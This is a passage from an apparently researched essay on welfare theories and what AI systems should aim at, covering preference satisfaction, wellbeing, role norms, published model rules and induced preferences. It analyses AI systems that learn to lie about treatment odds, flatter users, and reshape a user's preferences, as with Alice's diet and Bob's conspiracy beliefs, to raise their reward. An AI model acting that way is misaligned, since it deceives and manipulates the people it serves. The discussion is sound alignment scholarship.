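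Nobody thinks people are generally like that, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations cannot rule such possibilities out. The system cannot learn what human error looks like from behaviour alone, so someone has to tell it. Russell's supporters can reply that psychologists already know a good deal about error, for example that people run short of time and attention and misjudge very small probabilities. A system could include this in its model of the user and remain uncertain about the rest. That is a reasonable plan for flights, but it is harder to say whether wanting to hear that one's novel is wonderful is an error.

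In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a far more ambitious aim called coherent extrapolated volition. This is what humanity would collectively want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wish we were. An AI system would act on these wishes where they agreed. Part of the appeal is that such a system would not preserve the moral mistakes of its time. In much of the world, a system trained on ordinary opinion in 1800 would have treated slavery as acceptable, and today's opinions may contain errors as bad.

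The proposal has the same difficulties as imagining one fully informed adviser, and it also requires combining billions of them. Kazeev and Phan object that developers would have to solve the whole extrapolation problem before they had a target to train towards. They also worry about what the target might be. For example, if idealised humanity approved of some well-meant lies, a system following its wishes would tell them.

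Kazeev and Phan try to keep what is attractive about reflection without calculating its result. They think people already broadly agree that they want to deal with an AI that is "accurate rather than flattering, honest rather than validating", and they turn this into minimum requirements that no preference can override. The system must aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Developers can check each requirement against something other than approval, for example by scoring forecasts against events or comparing the confidence a model expresses with its internal probabilities. Beyond these requirements, the system adapts to the people it serves. It might give different career advice to someone who puts family first and someone who puts independence first, because no external benchmark shows either of them to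 be wrong.

A critic can object that this floor is the product of one culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that they argue from within a tradition, but reply that accuracy can be checked against reality and competence against results, whereas views about gender roles can only come from asking people. The reply works for accuracy, but it doesn't explain why the floor includes these four requirements and not, say, kindness. That choice is a value judgement. Commercial pressure is a more practical worry, since users can leave an honest assistant for a flattering one. Kazeev and Phan partly concede this, and would let a model write a persuasive sales pitch as long as it didn't make up a customer's testimonial.

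On their definition, an answer is also dishonest if it strategically leaves things out to win approval. A chatbot would be dishonest if it mentioned only the novelist's best sentences, as if that were its whole opinion. It would not be deceiving her if she had asked for only the good points and knew that was what she was getting.

Another way to look past passing wishes is to change how systems represent what people care about. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick models of value", structured descriptions that would help a system tell enduring values from fleeting preferences. It argues that this distinction is hard to make with simple rankings or utility functions. A system might record the novelist's wish for a compliment tonight separately from her lasting wish to write well, but it would still need evidence that she has the lasting wish.

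### Aiming at wellbeing directly

If wants are only evidence of welfare, as Hausman and McPherson hold, a system with better evidence ought to use it. A chatbot that talks to someone every day for a year could notice that they sleep badly after certain conversations or have stopped mentioning their friends, which nobody could learn from a thumbs-up. Judging systems by results also removes one incentive to please, because, as Kazeev and Phan put it, "an outcome referent, unlike a rater, cannot be flattered". They want developers to judge medical advice by whether it produces health and a business plan by whether it produces a business. But they let the user choose the goal, whereas a system that aimed at wellbeing would have to judge the goal as well.

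An AI system that aimed at its user's wellbeing would act differently depending on its theory of wellbeing. If a man spent every evening talking to a chatbot, one built on hedonism would keep him company for as long as this gave him more pleasure than his alternatives, and it would flatter him if flattery added to his pleasure. A chatbot built on desire theory would help him find friends if he longed for them, but would carry on talking if he had never wanted any. One built on an objective list that included friendship would nudge him towards other people even if he showed no interest in them.

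A designer could follow the advice on which the three theories agree, as they do about most lonely people, and leave the rest to the user. This is sensible, but it gives no guidance about the contented man who has never wanted friends, and he is the user for whom aiming at wellbeing would make the most difference. Any chatbot that encourages him to join a choir is acting on its developer's view of a good life.

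Paternalism is easier to accept when the user is a child. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. The company was willing to judge what is good for teenagers in a way it avoids with adults. Someone who wants the same treatment for adults has to explain why an adult's judgement deserves no more deference than a teenager's, perhaps by pointing to conditions, such as addiction, in which adults often judge badly.

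An AI system that aims at good outcomes can also be rewarded for lying. Kazeev and Phan note that people often do better with inflated beliefs about their prospects, and that exaggerated confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to stick to it. Suppose a treatment cures 60% of those who finish it. If the system tells 100 patients the truth, 50 finish and 30 recover. If it tells them the treatment almost always works, 70 finish and 42 recover, so a system that learned only from the number of recoveries would learn to exaggerate.

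Kazeev and Phan's solution is to limit the system to honest answers. It chooses the one with the best outcome, without considering whether a lie would do more good. It may still choose its emphasis and timing, as a tactful doctor does. In the example, twelve fewer patients recover under this rule, so someone who cares only about wellbeing will want a reason to accept it. One reason is that patients who found out the chatbot had lied would stop believing it, even when it told them something urgent. That supports honesty as a general policy, even though some individual lies would have helped.

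### Following norms for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject both actual and informed preferences as a target for AI. They call a cluster of four theses "preferentism" and object to each one.

The first thesis is that people behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people systematically depart from this, and that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. For example, someone might turn down a job because it would be dishonest or dull, and a number assigned to the job would leave out that reason.

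The second thesis is that expected utility theory is the standard of rationality for both people and machines. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a rational agent can have gaps in its preferences, like Thoma's flat-hunter, who has no exact rate at which to trade space for a shorter commute. Agents also can't use the theory to judge what is worth preferring, only to work out how to pursue what they already prefer.

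The third thesis holds that an AI system is aligned with one person when it maximises the satisfaction of that person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for narrow jobs such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually say how much comfort they would give up to save an hour. The thesis fails for an assistant that helps someone with everything for years, because their preferences will change, differ between settings, and depend on other people's.

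The fourth thesis extends the idea to groups, so that a system serving many people should maximise their preferences added together. Its best support is a theorem of Harsanyi's. Suppose that everyone, and the AI system too, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory and shares the same beliefs about the facts. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

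U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people's utilities may not be comparable, and that the answers developers collect often measure something other than welfare. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that could produce copyrighted short stories, but their enjoyment doesn't determine whether the model should produce them.

Current training methods don't compute Harsanyi's sum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a proof that pooling many people's comparisons, as reinforcement learning from human feedback does, amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. With three options, each voter's favourite gets two points and their second choice gets one. Suppose 60 raters like blunt answers best, then polite ones, then flowery ones, while 40 like polite answers best, then flowery, then blunt. Blunt answers get 120 points, polite answers 140 and flowery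 answers 40, so the model learns to be polite. If the comparisons had left out flowery answers, blunt answers would have won by 60 to 40. The result therefore depends on whether the comparisons include an option that no rater liked best. The method also ignores how strongly each rater felt.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role, as people already do when they judge tutors and doctors. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor to give hints, and a pupil demands the full solution. The model should keep giving hints, because that is its role as a tutor. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that much existing training already works this way, whatever its designers call it. When raters mark an answer as more helpful or less harmful, they are usually judging how well it meets a standard rather than reporting what they would personally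 like, so their preferences serve as data about that standard.

For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps them make a better-informed choice without pretending to know which option is best. It puts their values ahead of a passing request and refuses to help them hurt others. If someone angry asks for help with revenge, it might try to talk them out of it.

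The standards would come from negotiation among everyone with a stake in the system, an approach philosophers call contractualist. An obvious objection is that people won't agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that developers could use the norms people would agree to if they negotiated, that many disagreements are harmless because people can use different systems, and that a few shared rules are much easier to agree on than a ranking of every possible outcome. The last point is persuasive, since people with very different ideas of a good life do share traffic laws. Relying on hypothetical agreement is riskier, because someone has to guess what people would agree to, just as someone has to guess what a fully informed person would want.

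Another problem, which Kazeev and Phan raise, is that people might agree on bad norms. They cite survey data in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable, and they think a negotiation among people who tolerate bribery could endorse it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour standards that developers can justify to each person affected, on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. That would give the people bribery harms a veto. But it requires a view about which objections are reasonable, and a negotiation cannot supply one if the negotiators disagree about that.

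Role norms also protect users only as well as the role is designed. A company could advertise a companion app as a devoted admirer, and its customers might agree to that. Endless praise would then count as performing the role well. A critic would have to argue that the role itself was bad for the customers, which is a claim about their welfare.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The two companies' published rules mix these aims. Both reject engagement as a goal in itself. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for the company. If a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan but needs only coding hints and help with emails, the model should compare the plans and point out that the free one may be enough. OpenAI also says it intends to train for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves the company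 to decide which time spent with a chatbot is good for people.

In January 2026, Anthropic published what it calls a constitution for its chatbot, Claude. The constitution asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. It says Claude should not encourage reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. It also warns against paternalism and tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

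The main difference is that OpenAI starts from instructions, while Anthropic starts from concern for the user and treats what they would endorse on reflection as a test. OpenAI's models should think about how to help users achieve their long-term goals, but should never pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor imply. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say but must not message the colleague itself. When a request is ambiguous, the model may assume that the user has a weak preference for things like truth, kindness and self-actualisation. OpenAI's rules are therefore closer to serving requests, supplemented by role norms, and Anthropic's are closer to serving users' wellbeing and what they would want on reflection.

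The novelist might notice the difference between OpenAI's rules and Anthropic's. OpenAI lists avoiding sycophancy among its defaults, and says that users can explicitly override even the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. Under its rules, a model should generally roast a user who asks to be roasted, so it should probably praise one who asks for praise, perhaps after a polite warning. Anthropic's rules give Claude more reason to find out whether the novelist would still want praise after thinking about it. Written rules do not guarantee behaviour, though, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its own.

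The table applies the four aims to her request, with separate rows where versions of an aim disagree.

| What the chatbot aims at | What it does when she asks for endless praise | What would change its response |
|---|---|---|
| What she asks for | Praises every chapter, perhaps after checking once that she means it | She withdraws the instruction |
| What she would want on reflection | Finds out what the praise is for, and offers criticism if she hopes to improve | Good evidence that, having thought about it, she writes only for fun and wants only praise |
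| Kazeev and Phan's floor | Refuses to call a weak chapter good, but can point out what works if she knows that is all she is getting | Nothing she prefers can remove the limit on dishonesty |
| Her wellbeing, according to hedonism | Praises her for as long as this makes her happier overall | Signs that the praise is wearing off or setting her up for a worse disappointment |
| Her wellbeing, according to desire theory | Weighs her wish for praise against her other wants, such as finding a publisher | A change in what she wants, or in how strongly |
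| Her wellbeing, according to an objective list | Criticises her work, if achievement and self-knowledge are on the list | Evidence that criticism would make her give up writing |
| Norms for a good assistant | Encourages her without misleading her, and leaves the decision about the book to her | A different agreed role, such as an adoring fan in a game |

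## Whether a person gains when a want is created or lowered and then met

The novelist wanted praise before she opened a chatbot. Someone could instead give her a new want and then satisfy it, or persuade her to stop wanting what she can't have. Either way, a larger share of her wants would be met. On the simplest desire theory, this makes her better off, which many people who otherwise like the theory find hard to accept.

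### A craving with a free supply

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines telling a believer in the summing theory that he is about to improve their life, then injecting them with an addictive drug. From then on, they wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire, the injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, but the desire becomes very painful if it goes unmet for an hour. Parfit supplies all the drug they need, so they can satisfy each craving at once and spend the rest of the day as before.

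Most people would refuse Parfit's offer, and if he injected them anyway, they would wish to be cured. But that wish might be fairly weak, because the addiction would affect them so little. They might dislike the thought of being addicted to anything and find it a nuisance to carry supplies.

Suppose the morning craving has strength 10, the wish to be free of addiction has strength 3, and each counts once a day. Without the drug, the person has their wish, which adds 3. With the drug, they satisfy the craving but not the wish, which gives 10 − 3 = 7. The drug therefore adds 4 points a day, or 1,460 a year. In general, with c for the strength of the craving and w for the strength of the wish, the daily gain is

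(c − w) − w = c − 2w

The drug counts as a benefit whenever the craving is more than twice as strong as the wish to be free of it, and a more addictive drug counts as a bigger benefit. Parfit thinks this is plainly wrong. He says you don't have to be a hedonist to believe that having and satisfying this series of desires does a person no good.

In a later essay on Parfit's arguments, Heathwood doubts that Parfit's case is possible. The person would have to want the injection very strongly, know that it is happening, still want it while it happens, and yet get no pleasure from it. If the injections are pleasant, Parfit has done much the same as a friend who introduces someone to a harmless food that they come to crave and get to eat every day. The word "addiction" may also mislead readers, since psychologists define addiction partly by the distress or harm it causes, and Parfit's case involves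 neither. If the injections hold no appeal and the person merely reaches for the syringe, the craving is not genuine attraction, so satisfying it doesn't count on a theory that counts only genuine attraction.

This is a good answer to the case as Parfit describes it. But it implies that anyone who gives us a harmless, enjoyable craving and a steady supply of what we crave has made us better off. That seems right for morning coffee, though it is harder to believe that fifty such habits would make a life far better than one or two.

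### Ways to discount the craving

A desire theorist could instead ignore desires that people would prefer not to have. This would exclude the addict's craving, because the addict has a meta-preference (a preference about their own preferences) against it. Parfit rejects this reply. Someone in severe pain has an intense desire not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have that desire, because without it the state would not be painful. If unwanted desires don't count, the theory implies that it cannot be bad for this person to be in great pain.

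A stricter version counts only desires that people positively want to have. Heathwood objects that this excludes too much, since animals and people who never think about their own desires can still have good or bad lives. Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that someone who wants to change a person's preferences without violating their meta-preferences can change the meta-preferences first. If Parfit's drug also made people glad to crave it, the craving would pass the test, even though the drug would have interfered with them more.

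Parfit's solution is to count only global desires, those about a whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. People offered the drug would prefer not to become addicted, and would later prefer to be cured. The morning cravings don't count under this theory, because people have already taken them into account when forming these global preferences.

Parfit supports this theory with a choice between fifty superb years and an endless, drab life with nothing bad in it and a few small pleasures each day. If a superb year is worth 1,000 points and a drab one is worth 1, the summing theory ranks the drab life higher once it lasts more than 50,000 years. Parfit thinks the fifty years would be better however long the drab life lasted. Heathwood replies that most people would trade fifty superb years for a hundred years each 95% as good, and then trade those for two hundred years each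 95% as good as those. After ninety such trades, each year is about 1% as good as the original ones, but the life is unimaginably long. Anyone who still prefers the fifty years has to say which trade was a mistake.

The global theory also needs a clearer definition. Heathwood notes that even the desire to become a philosopher isn't about one's whole life, and that this morning's injection is a part of life that someone could consider as a whole. Some people have no global desires, and some global desires deserve little respect. After a severe religious upbringing, someone might have a lasting wish to be rid of innocent pleasures that they enjoy every day, and the global theory would imply that they are better off without them.

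The philosopher Christoph Fehige proposed a simpler rule, antifrustrationism. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, this is the view that a frustrated preference is bad, but a satisfied one is no better than no preference at all. In Fehige's words, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." The formula loses its plus term:

W = − Σ (strength of each frustrated desire)

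The addict now scores −3 a day however strong the craving is, compared with 0 without the drug. On this view, giving someone new wants and satisfying them cannot justify frustrating a want they already have.

A problem for antifrustrationism is that no life can score above zero. The cellist who won her place in the orchestra and whose sister recovered, but whose neighbours kept shouting, scores −2 instead of 12. A person in a dreamless coma, with no desires, scores 0 and so counts as better off than the cellist. Falling in love creates many wants, and satisfying them all would add nothing. An antifrustrationist can reply that most people already want love, so finding it ends a frustration. That explains the usual case, but the view still implies that someone who was content alone gains nothing by falling happily in love.

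Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, suggests a less drastic change. Most people would rather not have a headache than have one, but they feel neutral about not having one. If satisfying that preference were a positive good, people could improve their lives by acquiring more wants not to have headaches. Bykvist therefore counts something as good for a person only if they have a positive attitude towards it; preferring it to the alternative is not enough. Parfit's addict plausibly feels about the injection as other people feel about not having a headache. The addict doesn't look forward to the injection itself, which prevents the agony of going without but adds nothing good. The drug therefore no longer looks like a benefit, while the cellist's place in the orchestra still counts in full. This change has fewer drawbacks than the others, although it still counts satisfying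 a craving as good for anyone who enjoys it.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In the early 1980s the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to challenge utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If people stop wanting what they cannot get, a society can satisfy their wants while offering them very little. Elster distinguished this unconscious adjustment from deliberately cultivating wants that one can satisfy, as a Stoic might.

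Suppose a girl has a desire of strength 9 to stay at school, but her family takes her out. Under the summing formula, her frustrated desire contributes −9. If she stops wanting an education, it contributes 0, and if she had stayed at school it would have contributed 9. Losing the desire therefore does her half as much good as satisfying it. Under Fehige's antifrustrationism, losing it does her just as much good, since both outcomes score 0. His rule therefore handles wants created by a drug well but does badly when people give up wants for lack of opportunity. If the girl also came to want her housework with strength 9, the summing formula would give her new life the same score as the one she had hoped for.

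Sen's contented labourers and housewives may have given up wants in this way. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and seem not to have felt anything was wrong until a government programme told them about their situation. She also described Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala and did not protest at earning less than the men there. Like Sen, Nussbaum concluded that such contentment is a poor guide to how well people are doing.

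H. E. Baber replied in 2007 that people in Nussbaum's examples may not prefer their circumstances at all. Jayamma may put up with low pay only because the alternative is no pay, which doesn't mean she prefers low pay to equal pay. If she would accept an offer of equal pay, a desire theorist can say that she is worse off without it. It seems that many people who have stopped complaining would still accept a better option. Baber's reply doesn't help with someone who would turn the better option down. A desire theorist has to say that this person loses nothing by going without it, unless their other wants suffer.

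In 2009 Donald Bruckner argued that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth acting on. His test is whether the person endorses the new preference on reflection. Zinke gives the example of Ann, a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice. Singing lessons won't help, so her parents would do well to interest her in painting or sport. Ann might be glad, years later, that she took up painting, whereas the fox might be embarrassed to learn why it stopped wanting grapes. But the standards people use when they reflect can also adapt. A woman raised to believe that schooling is not for girls may sincerely endorse her lack of interest in it.

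Zinke considers another rule, to satisfy people's existing preferences and change them only when that is impossible. This rule treats Ann's case differently from the schoolgirl's, because someone could have let the girl stay at school. But if satisfaction is all that matters, there is no reason to start with existing preferences. Zinke suspects the rule depends instead on valuing autonomy, in the sense of people shaping their own preferences.

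### Making people want whatever happens

Zinke also imagines a "preference adjustment machine", which deletes all of a person's unmet preferences and makes the person want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, for example, the person will passionately want it to be even. Under the summing formula, this person gets the highest possible score.

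*The Desire Machine* describes a similar device and compares it with Nozick's experience machine. Unlike someone in Nozick's machine, a person who has been through the desire machine really has what they want, and they enjoy it too, so both desire theory and hedonism imply that the procedure is worth undergoing. But they no longer want anything to be different, and they sink into lethargy.

A desire theorist might object that the new desires don't grow coherently out of the old ones. *The Desire Machine* answers that an adult's desires don't coherently extend their desires at five either, and nobody thinks growing up is a mistake. A lack of coherence could at most show that entering the machine is irrational, not that people inside are badly off, since their desires are still satisfied.

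The paper's own remedy is to treat desires as more or less fitting, as fear is fitting when its object is dangerous. A satisfied desire then adds to welfare in proportion to both its strength and how fitting it is:

W = Σ (fittingness × strength of each satisfied desire)

If fittingness runs from 0 to 1, a desire of strength 10 that an injustice should continue might have a fittingness of 0.05, so satisfying it would add only 0.5 to welfare. Fittingness can vary with who has the desire, so dog food is fitting for a dog to want but not for its owner. Even so, the theory needs a standard of what is worth wanting that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. The paper accepts that this gives up pure subjectivism about welfare.

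Heathwood prefers to accept the original theory's verdict, at least in a milder case. In this case, a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you. You would have to give up seeing your present friends and family forever, but a "complacency pill" would gradually make you want the new life and stop missing the old one. Your old life is good, with some disappointments, but the new one would satisfy far more of your desires. Heathwood would refuse the offer without hesitation, but believes the new life would be better for him. He adds that refusing doesn't seem irrational, because it may be rational to aim at something besides one's own welfare.

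An online essay, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, questions whether people can really cherish those they love if they would abandon them for whatever brought more wellbeing. A desire theorist can partly answer this with Barrett's distinction between wanting something for one's own sake and wanting it for someone else's. Someone who refuses the pill may be thinking of the children they would leave behind, whose loss the summing formula was never meant to measure. But many people with no dependants would also refuse, and would say they were protecting their own lives.

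### Implanted wants

The person knows what is happening in the preference machine and complacency pill cases, but not in another case Heathwood mentions, where subliminal advertising brainwashes people into wanting a silly gadget. Desire theorists can easily explain the harm if buying the gadget leaves someone short of money for things they care about more. To test the theory, we should suppose instead that the gadget is free and harmless, and that the person is delighted with it.

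Another person might want the same gadget equally strongly because a friend let them try it. If both get it, the summing formula gives them the same score, because it includes whether each desire is satisfied and how strong it is, but not where it came from. An objective list theorist can avoid this problem by including being manipulated among the things that are bad for people, as Parfit suggests. Someone who treats wants as evidence of welfare can disregard a want that manipulation produced.

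A desire theorist can point out that most people want not to be manipulated, so brainwashing frustrates at least one desire. But as with Parfit's drug, satisfying a strong enough new desire will outweigh that frustration, and the brainwashing could also remove the desire not to be manipulated. The theorist could instead count only autonomous desires, but everyone's tastes come partly from parents, schools and accidents of birth, so the theorist has to explain which influences disqualify a desire and why.

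One test that might help is whether the person would still have the desire after learning its origin. This would exclude some implanted desires, but someone who learned that a clever campaign had started her drinking tea would probably keep drinking it.

The desire theorist can also hold that brainwashing wrongs people without making them worse off, just as a successful sadist can be better off and still deserve condemnation. This position is consistent, but it is hard to explain to the victims, who will often complain that the brainwashing was bad for them.

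### Wants that change with time

Desires also change without anyone interfering. Richard Brandt called this "the fundamental difficulty" for desire theories, because a person may now want something that they didn't want before and will later wish had never happened.

Heathwood's example is a man who has wanted for twenty years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but comes to dread it as the day approaches. If his earlier desire counts in proportion to how long it lasted, it could outweigh his terror on the day, and it would be good for him if his friends pushed him out of the plane. This suggests ignoring past desires. R. M. Hare's rule does this by counting only "now-for-now and then-for-then preferences", which are desires about what happens while one has them.

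Hare's rule may exclude too much. If the man stays at home and bitterly regrets it for years, perhaps it would have been better for him to force himself to jump. Hare's rule doesn't count that regret, because it is a later desire about an earlier day. It would be more plausible in the birthday case to count present desires and later desires about the past, but not earlier desires about the future. Heathwood suggests a reason for this asymmetry. People can't yet experience the satisfaction of a desire about the future, but they often know that their desires about the present and past have been satisfied. This reason holds only if awareness matters to welfare.

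Other philosophers point out that people want some desires met only if they still have them at the time, and others met regardless. The man probably wanted to skydive only if he would still want to when the time came. But he wants to be buried beside his parents even though he doesn't expect to want anything by then. Bykvist gives the example of his own present desire to be honest and healthy, which he wants met even in a future where he has become dishonest and lazy and no longer cares. A pill that made him a contented liar would frustrate the desire he has now, but under Hare's rule there would be nothing wrong with the result.

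Bykvist also shows that two natural principles contradict each other when a person's attitudes depend on which life they lead. One is that a life is good for someone if and only if they would favour it while leading it. The other is that if someone would prefer life A to life B whichever they led, then A is better for them. Suppose a woman can become a folk fiddler in Sweden or a philosopher in Oxford. Bykvist gives the following numbers for her attitudes to each life. Positive numbers mean that she favours a life, negative numbers that she disfavours it, and zero that she is neutral.

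| | Attitude to fiddling | Attitude to philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| If she becomes a fiddler | 0 | −2 |
| If she becomes a philosopher | 8 | 6 |

She prefers fiddling in either case, so by the second principle the fiddler's life is better for her. But she would be neutral about her life if she were a fiddler, and would favour it if she were a philosopher. By the first principle, only the philosopher's life is good for her, so the fiddler's life cannot be better.

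Bykvist gives up the second principle and concludes that what matters is how people feel about a life while they are leading it. This makes sense for the two careers, but it also gives a high score to anyone whose feelings adapt to whatever life they end up in, including someone who has taken the complacency pill. Mariqueo-Russell defends desire theory against several other objections without changing it, but accepts that unstable desires require a more complicated version.

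### When the same system measures wants and produces them

Economists usually avoid these puzzles by taking preferences as given and asking how well an economy satisfies them. According to the First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics, a competitive market reaches a Pareto efficient outcome under certain conditions, meaning that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The conditions include complete markets and buyers and sellers who take prices as given. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, points out that the theorem also assumes that preferences come from outside the system. This assumption fails if AI systems shape people's preferences by persuading them or controlling which options they notice.

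Suppose a gadget costs £8 and Maya would pay at most £5 for it, so she doesn't buy it. Then the seller's system, which has learned what persuades her, raises the most she would pay to £12. She buys the gadget, and an economist records a consumer surplus of £12 − £8 = £4. Judged by her earlier preference, she has paid £8 for something worth £5 to her and lost £3. The purchase is evidence of a gain only if her later preference, which the seller's system produced, is the right standard.

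The later preference might still be the right one. If the system had offered Maya a free trial and she had discovered that she loved the gadget, £12 would be the better estimate of its value to her, but the sales record would look the same.

Perrier argues that satisfying an induced preference doesn't do a person as much good as satisfying one they formed themselves, and builds this into the mathematics. A person's welfare becomes

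Wᵢ(xᵢ, rᵢ, s)

where xᵢ stands for the goods person i has, rᵢ for rights that affect their autonomy, and s for the institutions around them, including any rules about manipulation. If the economy prices, assigns, governs or holds fixed everything that affects autonomy, and some further conditions hold, the standard proof works again. The result is narrower than it may sound, because it compares outcomes only under the same institutions. It can't show whether Maya would be better off in an economy that banned the system's methods. The theorem also doesn't determine how much less an induced preference should count, which is the question that troubles philosophers.

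Another paper, also called *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), extends the worry to the second welfare theorem. Under that theorem, roughly, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. The paper argues that advanced AI systems could alter people's preferences and might hold several sets of preferences themselves, which would leave the government with no clearly defined welfare to aim at.

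A seller can also keep people from finding out what they already like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who learns her tastes from experience and a provider who chooses what she experiences. Suppose a restaurant always serves Maya chilli and aubergine together. The chilli is worth 5 to her and the aubergine −2, so each meal is worth 3. Each meal would also be worth 3 if the chilli were worth 1 and the aubergine 2, so however many she eats, she won't discover that she would be better off without the aubergine. More generally, people in the model learn their preferences when their experiences vary enough, and may fail to learn them when the same things keep coming together. Maya's orders would look like a settled taste for the dish, although the menu had kept her from learning her tastes more accurately.

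In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) concludes that choices and willingness to pay can't be the final measure of value once a system can satisfy "wants it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". Ruan would judge AI systems by whether they add to people's lasting capability to flourish. This test includes whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still change their minds about what they want.

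This moves from desire theory towards Sen and Nussbaum's approach, and raises the same question of who decides what flourishing includes. Ruan wants the people affected to help decide, but the systems they are judging may have shaped their views too. An observer can still check whether Maya could have refused the gadget, returned it or turned off the system that promoted it, without first deciding whether it was worth £5 or £12 to her. Those checks would show how free she was to choose, but not whether she gained £4 or lost £3.

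## Which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve

Maya's seller set out to change what she would pay, but an AI system can change people's wants without anyone intending it, if that is the easiest way to get a high score. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a user called Alice who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries works better than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and Alice ends up truly satisfied with a diet that might have horrified her at the start.

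Philosophers disagree about how to count desires that change over a person's life. The developers of Alice's assistant have a further problem, because its actions help determine which desires she will have when someone checks whether they are satisfied.

### A reward function that the system can alter

Engineers often model an AI system's choices as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s, the system takes an action a, and a rule T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total reward. If the reward stands for what a person wants, using this model means assuming that the person's wants never change.

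Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. They add the person's state of mind, θ (theta), which covers anything that affects how the person would judge an action, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The rule for what happens next becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each state of mind has its own reward function, R(s, a, s′; θ), and two states of mind can give the same step different scores. The name for this model is a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

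In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his original outlook. His two outlooks score the system's actions like this:

| | Bob's original outlook | Bob's outlook as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |

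Suppose the system runs for five steps and one outlook scores all of them. Bob's original outlook gives −500 to a system that always shows conspiracy theories and +50 to one that always does nothing. The conspiracy theorist's outlook gives +500 and −500. No policy is best by both standards, and Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous. In symbols, let V(π; θ) be the expected total reward of policy π when a single state of mind θ scores every step. The situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy π satisfies

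V(π; θ) ≥ V(π′; θ) for every policy π′ and every θ the person could reach.

Even if an engineer treats Bob's outlook as one more fact about the world and writes a single reward function that takes it into account, someone must still decide which outlook to use when scoring each step. Bob may start a step with one outlook and end it with another, and scoring the step by a third might give a different result from either.

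### Satisfying people moment by moment

It seems natural to let people judge each moment as they are at that moment. The system then maximises

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

where θₜ is the person's state of mind at step t. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. They argue that it is the closest match for recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time, since each click reflects the user's state of mind when clicking.

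Under real-time reward, the system scores highest by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob still has his original outlook. He has changed by the second step, so each step from then on scores +100. Over five steps the total is −100 + 4 × 100 = 300, whereas doing nothing scores only 5 × 10 = 50. Over H steps, influencing Bob scores 100H − 200 and doing nothing scores 10H, so influencing him scores higher when there are at least three steps. The system has this incentive without being told to change Bob, because his outlook affects its score.

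A supporter of real-time reward could accept this result, since 300 is more than 50 and the numbers already include Bob's initial objection, but only by assuming that scores from Bob's two outlooks are on the same scale. Comparing the scores also invites an endless contest between the outlooks. Bob could protect his original outlook by scoring the first conspiracy theory at −1,000, but the conspiracy theorist he becomes could then raise his own scores in response.

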